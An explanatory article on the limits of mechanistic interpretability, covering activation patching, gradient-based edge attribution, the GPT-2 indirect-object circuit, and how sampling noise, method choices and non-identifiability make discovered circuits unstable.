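# The limits of mechanistic interpretability: noisy results and the difficulty of making formal claims

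## What a mechanistic claim is and what counts as noise

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. Ordinary testing treats the network as a black box and records only its inputs and outputs, while a mechanistic study examines the values the network computes in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a model's internal computations and how they relate to its behaviour. Developers design the training procedure that sets the network's parameters, but they don't specify these computations, so researchers have to work them out after training.

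*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares mechanistic interpretability to taking apart an engine. The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. The result is a mechanistic claim, which states that certain parts, working in a certain way, produce a certain behaviour. An example is "These components detect the repeated name and suppress it." A statement about accuracy, such as "The model picks the right name 99% of the time", is not a mechanistic claim because it could be true whatever went on inside the model.

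### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial token vector and everything added so far.

Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens ("attending" to those with high weights) and copies over a weighted mix of the information at their positions. An MLP layer transforms the information in each position's vector separately. At the last position, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

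An activation is any number or vector that the network computes from an input, such as a head's output or the residual stream at one layer and position. Activations change with the input, unlike parameters, which are fixed after training. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that they take to represent one property of the input, such as "this word is a name".

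A circuit is a subset of a model's components and of the connections between them, called edges, that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) formally defines a circuit as any set of edges that links input to output, so a set can qualify without explaining anything.

### The running example

Much of the later work has used the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) as a test case. The paper studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on a task called indirect object identification. The model has to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is right and "John" is plausible but wrong. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of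 the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

A simple procedure for solving the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that roughly follows this procedure. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Four other classes of head support this process or work against it.

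### One patching experiment

The main tool behind such claims is activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of these techniques for non-experts, explains that patching takes two prompts and three runs of the model. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for the TransformerLens software library, applies patching to the name task.

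The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, so the answer becomes "John". The first run processes the clean prompt and saves all its activations. The second run processes the corrupted prompt as a baseline. The third run processes the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the residual stream at one layer and token position with the saved clean version, then continues the computation.

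The notebook repeats this for 12 layers and 15 positions, 180 patches in all, and averages each over eight prompts. With the clean answer counted as right, the clean runs average a logit difference of 3.55 and the corrupted runs −3.55. The score for a patch is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

so 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour in full. A patched difference of 1.78, for instance, gives (1.78 + 3.55) / 7.10, or 0.75.

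The result is unusually tidy. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of the giver's name matters, and it recovers almost everything. Around layers 7 and 8 the information moves to the last token, and after that only a patch there works. Patching single heads identifies, among others, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (8.6 is head 6 of layer 8), all S-Inhibition Heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

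The two prompts differ only in who gives the bag, so the experiment can locate only information about that difference. Both prompts call for a name, so the patches reveal nothing about how the model recognises that a name should come next. Nanda adds in *Attribution Patching* that the experiment tracks where the information is, but not what the network computes with it. A different counterfactual input, the altered input that supplies the replacement activations, tests for different information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several for this sentence in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping the order of the names separates a name's value from its position, while introducing a third name tests for repetition itself.

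The direction of patching also determines what it tests. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

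Disabling a component in this way is called ablation. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

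Ablation is also the standard way to test a whole circuit. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and measures its faithfulness, which is how closely the remaining model matches the full one. With the other heads ablated and the MLP layers left alone, the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's score of 3.56, or 87% of its performance. A stricter test removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the two. A search for damaging combinations of heads found some whose removal made the two scores differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original score. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness and still leave out components that the model can use.

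Reusing the effect measured with a single patch also assumes that a head's effect stays the same when other heads change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) tested this in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* by forcing the outputs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Name Mover Head together. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect shifted by 2.62% of its typical size, though the worst single combination in a run was typically off by 17.4%. The assumption held fairly well for these heads, but testing it took two extra interventions per combination that ordinary one-at-a-time patching doesn't include.

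### Four things called noise

Researchers use "noise" for at least four different problems, and the cure for one often does nothing for another.

Take variation across inputs first. The quantity that patching measures is the indirect effect, the change in output that passes through one component when only that component switches to its counterfactual value. For a component e, a clean input x and a counterfactual input x′, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write it as

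S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

where M(x) is the value that e takes on input x, and Y is the output measure, here the logit difference. (The notebook's patches run the other way, from corrupted to clean, but the idea is the same.) For one pair of prompts this is an exact calculation with no uncertainty in it. It simply comes out differently for different pairs. Even before any patching, the logit difference in the eight prompts of the TransformerLens notebook ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the edges of GPT-2 small and found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) of about 0.5. An edge with an average effect of 0.2 logits would then commonly show anything from 0.1 to 0.3. More prompts pin down the average more precisely. They do not make the effect any more uniform, because the spread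 is a fact about the model.

The analysis itself also introduces variation across seeds and reruns. A random seed may determine which prompts a generator draws, or the starting point for training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. Two runs with different seeds can then disagree about the same model. Some variation remains even when every random choice is fixed, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on how the inputs are batched. Kadu and colleagues measured this by rerunning their experiments in reverse order with batches of 7 instead of 16. All 281 of their usable measurements on published circuit heads were more than ten times larger than the rounding noise, compared with only 111 of 268 for control heads with no claimed role in the task. Rounding is negligible for large effects, but it was enough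 to leave the comparison with the controls unresolved.

Another kind of error comes from the estimator. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching uses a linear approximation instead. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. Nanda puts the speed-up at roughly 30,000 times for patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He found the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs, but bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream. When Méloux and colleagues used the version of this method for edges, the coefficient of variation often rose above 1,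 meaning that the standard deviation of an edge's score was larger than its mean. Better approximations can reduce estimator error. Extra prompts reduce only the random part, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias in the linear formula.

The last kind of noise is leftover error, the part of a model's computation that an interpretation does not explain. In the running example, it is the missing 13%. This error need not be random, since the same circuit falls short by the same amount every time it is run on the same prompts. Some researchers call such error structureless noise, but that is a hypothesis. The unexplained part might contain a second mechanism, and its size alone cannot show whether it does.

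Noise that an experimenter adds on purpose is a fifth category and counts as an intervention. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used an early form of patching to study factual recall, corrupting the input by adding random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the words in question. The amount of noise is part of the experiment's design. Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore. Confusingly, "noising" is also the standard name for putting corrupted activations into a clean run, which may involve no random numbers.

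### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

Researchers usually measure agreement between circuits from two analyses of the same model with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

If two circuits have 200 edges each and share s of them, the index is s / (400 − s). An index of 0.80 then means about 178 shared edges, 0.56 about 144, and 0.04 about 15. The index is easy to misread, since at 0.56 each circuit shares 72% of its edges with the other. Méloux and colleagues obtained averages of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.56 when they resampled the dataset, a first sign that circuits can be unstable. The index also counts every edge equally, so two circuits that agree on a few powerful edges but differ on dozens of marginal ones will score as less similar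 than they may be in practice.

### Three strengths of claim about one circuit

"These 26 heads perform indirect object identification" is an informal claim. It gives a good idea of what the researchers found, but it does not specify which sentences it covers, what replaces the other heads when they are removed, or how closely the 26 heads must match the full model's behavior.

A statistical claim specifies these choices and an error rate. Shi and colleagues turned "the circuit does what the model does" into a test of this kind. On a random prompt, the probability that the circuit outscores the full model should lie within a chosen tolerance of one half. The indirect-object circuit failed this test, as well as their tests of whether removing it eliminates the model's ability to do the task and whether all its edges are needed. The first failure is compatible with 87% faithfulness, which measures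 how much of the model's performance the circuit recovers, because a circuit that is slightly but consistently worse than the model scores lower on nearly every prompt.

A proved claim covers every input in a defined set, rather than a sample. For example, one sentence template filled with two different names from a list of 100, with both orders of the names in the opening clause, gives 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 prompts. Running the circuit and the model on all of them would prove, rounding aside, a bound on how much their outputs differ on that set, but the bound would not cover a 101st name. Checking every input quickly becomes impossible for larger sets, so researchers are interested in compact proofs, which need far less computation.

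None of this by itself shows that the circuit is how the model does the task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions by whether they need associational, interventional or counterfactual evidence. Patching and ablation are interventions. They can show that changing a part changes the output, but concluding that the part is the mechanism takes further assumptions. In *Position*, which argues that "Validation is not identification," Lin and Liu (2026) audited 10 interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating these assumptions. The papers often relied on measures such as faithfulness instead. A second audit, of 30 papers, found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

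Researchers often test a proxy hypothesis, a narrower, measurable statement that stands in for a broad mechanistic claim. For example, "On prompts from these 15 templates, the 26 heads recover at least 80% of the logit difference" is a proxy for "these heads perform the task". How much the proxy supports the broader claim depends on how the two are linked.

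## How measurement variation reaches the circuit

A published circuit is the result of a series of calculations, and a small difference in an early step can change which edges the circuit includes. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a problem of statistical estimation. The researcher estimates a fixed quantity from a finite sample, and a different sample would have given a different estimate. Pollsters face the same problem and publish a margin of error, but circuit papers rarely include one.

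### From one input to a circuit

The chain starts with the indirect effect S(e, x, x′) of an edge e for one clean input x and its counterfactual x′. A claim about a whole task needs the expected value of this effect over a distribution D of input pairs:

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D

This expected value is the estimand, the quantity being estimated. D includes the sentence templates, the names that fill them and the rule for making counterfactuals. A researcher who changes any of these is estimating a different μ(e), so a different result is not necessarily an error.

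Nobody can run the model on all of D, so the researcher averages over n sampled pairs:

Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′)

A selection rule A then turns the averages into a circuit:

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

Here Λ stands for the rule's settings, such as how many edges to keep. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores, which often leaves edges that connect to nothing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used a greedy rule that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. But if an edge narrowly misses selection under this rule, everything upstream that could reach the output only through that edge is excluded too.

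Méloux and colleagues found that exact effects varied between single inputs with a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. Averaging over n independent inputs reduces the standard error by the square root of n, so it would be about 5% of the mean with 100 inputs and about 1.6% with 1,000. Whether 5% is small enough depends on how close together the edges' true effects are near the cut-off.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

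Exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge per input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 inputs would need about 65 million passes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this cost by applying Nanda's linear approximation to edges. Write z for the edge's value on the clean input and z′ for its value on the counterfactual. The estimate is

EAP(e) = (z′ − z) · ∇Y(x)

where ∇Y(x) is the gradient of the output measure at the clean input, taken at the point where the edge's value enters the next component. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from z to z′.

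For example, suppose the output measure equals the edge's value up to a ceiling of 2, and patching lowers that value from 4 to 0. The output falls from 2 to 0, so the exact effect is −2. But EAP scores the edge 0, because the output is at its ceiling when the edge has its clean value of 4, and the gradient there is zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at m points between the two inputs:

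EAP-IG(e) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇Y(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

This method blends the vectors that represent the tokens, because words themselves can't be blended. With m = 5, the made-up edge has a gradient of 1 at two of the points and 0 at the other three, which gives a score of −1.6. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps and found that using more made little difference. Méloux and colleagues tested plain EAP, this version, a version that interpolates between internal activations instead of inputs, and a "clean-corrupted" version that averages only the gradients at the two endpoints.

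On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated weakly with the effects measured by exact patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. For the outliers they examined, the output changed steeply near the clean value and then levelled off, so EAP's linear approximation overestimated the effect. On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered previously published circuits better than an automated search based on exact patching. A ranking can be useful even when the estimated sizes are wrong, as long as the most important edges are near the top.

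That proviso sometimes fails. On subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued a single edge that the model needs, from the input to the first MLP layer. Scores from integrated gradients correlated above 0.8 with exact effects on every task, higher than EAP's, but their ranking of edges was closer to the exact one than EAP's only among roughly the top 50.

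In Méloux and colleagues' data, EAP scores had a smaller absolute spread than exact effects, but their means were even smaller, so the coefficient of variation rose above 1. Relative spread is the right measure here because shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking.

Better formulas can remove some of this extra variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that integrated gradients gives every step along the path the same weight, even if the activation barely moves in one step and jumps in the next. They multiply each gradient by the activation's actual movement in that step:

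Σₖ ∇Y(xᵏ) · (zᵏ⁺¹ − zᵏ)

This quantity, called conductance, provably ranks separate branches correctly when the output is a sum of the branches' contributions, but integrated gradients can misrank them. In one counterexample, one branch contributes 2/3 to the output and another contributes 1, yet integrated gradients scores the weaker branch 11% higher. This happens because most of the change in the weaker branch's activation occurs over a stretch where it doesn't affect the output, and integrated gradients still counts that change.

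Wu and colleagues tested stability by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the four resulting circuits, across three tasks and four models. Measured by the Jaccard index, the circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

### Why a cut-off magnifies small errors

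Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9, and a researcher measures both on 100 inputs with independent errors. If the standard deviation across inputs is 0.5, each average has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.071. The true difference of 0.1 is then 1.41 standard errors, so the researcher would rank the edges in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the true difference is 0.71 standard errors, and the ranking would be wrong about 24% of the time. The researcher would need 400 inputs to bring that back down to 8%.

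(Real errors are not independent, since both edges see the same prompts. If a prompt raises both effects together, the shared part cancels and the ranking is safer than this. If it raises one and lowers the other, the ranking is worse.)

An 8% risk for one pair sounds tolerable, but a cut-off makes thousands of such comparisons at once. Effects in a network are mostly small, so edges tend to be crowded together where the cut-off falls. Suppose that near the cut-off there are ρ edges per logit of effect size, and that every average has standard error s. For two independent samples, the expected number of edges that the first selects and the second doesn't is roughly

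ρ × s / √π

Suppose a circuit has about 200 edges, with 8 edges for every 0.01 logits of effect near the cut-off (ρ = 800). If the standard error is 0.05 logits, a second sample replaces about 23 of the circuit's edges, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.80. If it is 0.10, the second sample replaces about 45 and the index drops to 0.63. The true effects are the same in both samples, and the strong edges appear in both circuits every time.

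The large number of irrelevant edges adds to the problem. If 30,000 edges had no effect and the cut-off were three standard errors, about 80 would still pass by chance, because selecting on absolute scores lets in errors of either sign. If the measurement were repeated, a different 80 or so would pass. In practice, many of these edges probably vary less than the important ones, so fewer would pass.

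Even an edge's sign can depend on the sample. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) scored edges on ten samples and left out those whose average score was practically zero. They found both positive and negative scores for 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on the name task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. A positive score means the edge helps the model do the task and a negative score means it hinders it, so these edges would help on some samples and hinder on others.

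### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the final circuits change in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer model with about a billion parameters) and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" so that the second year is later.

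Their main test was the bootstrap. From a dataset of n input pairs, they drew n pairs at random with replacement, so that some pairs appeared several times and others not at all, and reran the whole discovery procedure. They did this 100 times for each model and task and compared every pair of circuits. In separate tests they generated new datasets from the same source or paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard indices were:

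| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
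| Subject-verb | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject-verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Overall mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

With the same default method, the circuit for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement has only one edge. The method selected that edge every time, which makes the perfect score in the table less impressive. The overall means also cover different sets of tasks, because the study didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five combinations that all three tests share, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is wider than the overall means suggest.

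The gap is odd because the bootstrap imitates drawing a fresh sample of the same size, so two bootstrap circuits should disagree about as much as two circuits from new datasets. Méloux and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than individual edges survive sampling noise. But the tests probably differ in some other way too. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the circuit error (the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's) was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, and resampling alone is unlikely to produce such a large difference. The low bootstrap figures are therefore good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but weaker evidence about how resampling compares with paraphrasing.

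Wu and colleagues found less consistent circuits across other paraphrases. In GPT-2 small, the subject-verb templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. If a dataset mixes such templates, part of the apparent noise across inputs comes from differences between the groups, and the average describes neither group well.

Circuits looked less stable in the larger models under the bootstrap. On the name task, the two Llama models scored 0.39 and 0.34, against 0.67 for GPT-2 small. But the Llama circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of the inputs, so it is hard to tell whether the lower stability comes from model size or from the method's failure to find a working circuit.

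All of these circuits came from the EAP family of methods. Méloux and colleagues argue that other methods face the same difficulty because they also average over finite data and then apply a discrete selection rule. That seems likely, though their results could be much more or less unstable.

Researchers can also use the bootstrap to choose edges. Nikankin and colleagues reran the scoring on ten resamples and kept only edges whose scores were reliably positive or reliably negative. On validation data, this filter improved a measure of how well circuits perform the task in all six combinations of model and task tested. It worsened a measure of how closely the circuit matches the full model's behavior, including its mistakes, in four of the six. The filter presumably discarded some edges that the model uses.

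Their confidence interval is also too narrow because they divide the standard deviation of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of resamples. That standard deviation is already an estimate of the standard error. With ten resamples, the division makes the interval about three times too narrow, and more resamples would narrow it further without adding any data.

### Seven analyses of one model

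Even with fixed data, the researcher must choose an estimator, a way of combining scores across inputs, and a replacement value for ablated edges. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. Each cell below gives the number of edges, then the Jaccard index with the median circuit. "Corrupted" means the replacement value comes from the counterfactual input.

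| Estimator | Combined by | Replacement | Greater-Than | Indirect object | Subject-verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted | 23 / 0.417 | 3 / 0.286 | 18 / 0.536 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted | 17 / 0.098 | 12 / 0.125 | 24 / 0.531 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted | 10 / 0.086 | 6 / 1.000 | 21 / 0.840 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 28 / 1.000 | 7 / 0.182 | 24 / 0.960 |
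| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean by position | 33 / 0.298 | 6 / 1.000 | 22 / 0.808 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted | 16 / 0.571 | 7 / 0.182 | 25 / 1.000 |
| Clean-corrupted | sum | corrupted | 16 / 0.419 | 9 / 0.071 | 16 / 0.577 |

The lowest value, 0.071, comes from a circuit of nine edges and one of six that share a single edge. On Greater-Than, the circuits of 10 and 28 edges share three. A reader who saw only one circuit from either pair could not tell how much the two disagree.

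Other low values come mostly from differences in circuit size. The 16-edge circuit that scores 0.571 on Greater-Than lies entirely inside the 28-edge median circuit, since 16/28 is 0.571. Size also explains the most extreme value the study reports for the base model, Llama-3.2-1B. On the name task, one method returned 448 edges and another returned 7, for an index of 0.016. The larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, since 7/448 rounds to 0.016.

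On the name task in this experiment, circuits of 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12 edges all gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs when the replacement values came from the counterfactual. Since the error was the same across these circuits, the edges may be contributing very little, and the methods may be selecting different small sets of edges that all fail to do the task. Comparing these circuits with an empty one would settle whether the edges contribute. The error also depends on the replacement values: two of the analyses selected the same six edges but had errors of 69% and 82%, because they replaced the rest of the model's activations with different values.

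Results were most consistent for subject-verb agreement, where no index was below 0.53. Sensitivity to settings evidently depends a lot on the task, but three tasks are too few to say what is typical.

### Changing the strength of the intervention

Méloux and colleagues also varied the counterfactual inputs for GPT-2 small. They made these inputs by adding Gaussian noise to the token vectors at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, then measured how much the circuits differed at each amplitude. The relative spread of the Jaccard index peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2.

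One possible explanation is that very weak noise leaves the model's answer intact and very strong noise destroys it, while at some amplitude in between the outcome depends on the particular noise sample. In any case, more data would not make the results at different amplitudes agree, because each amplitude defines its own μ(e), and an edge that matters for a small disturbance may not matter for a large one. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend sweeping the amplitude and reporting where the circuit changes.

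*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without using a counterfactual. It computes gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt, averages them, and looks for directions that recur across prompts. Components that account for much of the recurring part rank highest. On GPT-2 small, the top ten were all heads from the published name circuit. The ranking avoids the choice of counterfactual, but the evaluation still depends on it, because it replaces the top components' activations with corrupted ones.

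### A stable core and a changing periphery

Since the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, circuits with a low index may still share a stable core of important edges. Méloux and colleagues raise this possibility, and their data give it some support. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits for GPT-2 small, found with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. All the circuits therefore left out the same 98.6% of edges, which the Jaccard index doesn't count as agreement. Four of the 464 edges appeared in more than 80% of circuits. The most frequent, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. About half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

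*Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, and directly measures how far the resulting circuits nest across three random seeds. For the name task, the median Jaccard index was 0.53, but the median containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger, was 0.93. In a pair with those two values, the larger circuit would be about 1.7 times the size of the smaller. Since the training concentrates the behaviour, circuits in ordinary models may nest less fully.

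Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, looked for a core of edges that survive every choice of pruning threshold. He took graphs of features and their connections, each built for a single prompt, and pruned every graph in nine ways that differed only in their thresholds. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean Jaccard index between prunings was only 0.33, but the edges that survived all nine carried 81% of the total edge weight. Thresholds remove light edges first, however, so the surviving edges are bound to be heavy. A patching test is more convincing. Patching the core's features shifted the output 57% as far as patching every feature that appeared in any pruning, compared with 20% for the same number of random features.

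How much the periphery matters also depends on how researchers use the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With two different draws of the example prompts, the edges overlapped by 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on the other, but the steering vectors were nearly the same (cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 is identical). The vectors average over many features, so swapping a few edges barely changes them. The unstable edges therefore matter little for steering, but they would be a serious problem for someone claiming that a particular edge carries a particular piece of information.

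An unstable edge can still be important. If two edges can do the same job, a discovery method may pick one in some samples and the other in the rest, and a core limited to edges found in every sample would exclude both. To separate core from periphery, a paper would have to report how often each edge appears and how large its effect is, not just one average index for the whole circuit.

### What a stability score can settle

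Méloux and colleagues propose a reporting standard in which researchers bootstrap their data at least 100 times and call a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, researchers would add a warning about the circuit's structure. Méloux and colleagues describe the 0.8 threshold as tentative. In their own bootstrap results, only the circuit with a single edge passes.

A fixed threshold is a weak test because chance overlap depends on the circuit's size. Two random sets of 20 edges out of 32,491 would almost never share an edge, but random sets overlap heavily when each includes most of the available components. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports an index of 0.78 to 0.80 for repeated extractions from the same model, which looks close to passing. However, random selections of the same size from the sparser models scored 0.75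 to 0.77. An index of 0.8 can therefore be strong evidence of stability for a circuit with few of the available components, but very weak evidence for one with most of them.

A high stability score is also no evidence that the circuit is right. As Wu and colleagues note, a method that returned the same circuit for every task would have perfect stability. A biased estimator can also score high by making the same mistake in every resample. Papers should report the score with a measure of faithfulness, and for small circuits it makes sense to include the number of edges too.

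Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, where the result changes with the data or settings, from non-identifiability, where several different explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. More inputs or a better estimator may remove some of the instability, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. The bootstrap results for GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around more than one level of overlap. This could happen because the method switches between distinct circuits, but a few edges near the cut-off could produce the same pattern. Stable results do not rule out non-identifiability either, because a selection rule that always breaks ties in the same way would return the same circuit every time, even if another fitted the evidence just as well.

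## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two circuits that share few edges may be separate mechanisms or partial descriptions of the same one. Edge overlap alone can't show which, because a network can carry the same information along several routes. Researchers also need to know what each circuit computes and whether their tests can distinguish between explanations.

### When several explanations fit equally well

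*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of non-identifiability. A model receives an input X that is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A, where B is set to 0, gives the same output as the model on every input. So do a circuit with only B and a circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because A alone and B alone are the same size, and it rules out the only circuit that describes the whole model.

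Interventions on single nodes do distinguish the circuits. If the experimenter forces A to 0 while X is 1, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. If A is instead forced to 1 while X is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the model every time. So the ambiguity depends on the test as well as the network, and a stricter test can sometimes remove it.

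In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), whose group later ran the bootstrap tests on circuits, studied how common this ambiguity is. They trained networks so small that they could check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

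They first ran every possible sub-network on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 circuits that made no errors. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, working forward from the inputs. A neuron often allows several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if activations of 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

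They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could implement them. They tested each match by intervening on both the algorithm and the network. They set an intermediate variable in the algorithm to the value it takes on another input, made the corresponding swap in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still matched. Both algorithms passed with a perfect score, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways. This standard test therefore did not single out one algorithm, or one location for it.

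These totals exaggerate the disagreement by counting a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra edge as two. But they also omit some explanations, because the search for interpretations never assigned a gate to a group of neurons. The trend with size is more informative than any single total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

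Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models do a huge number of tasks, which might make their circuits less ambiguous, but their far larger size might have the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues also tested a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were as small as the toy networks.

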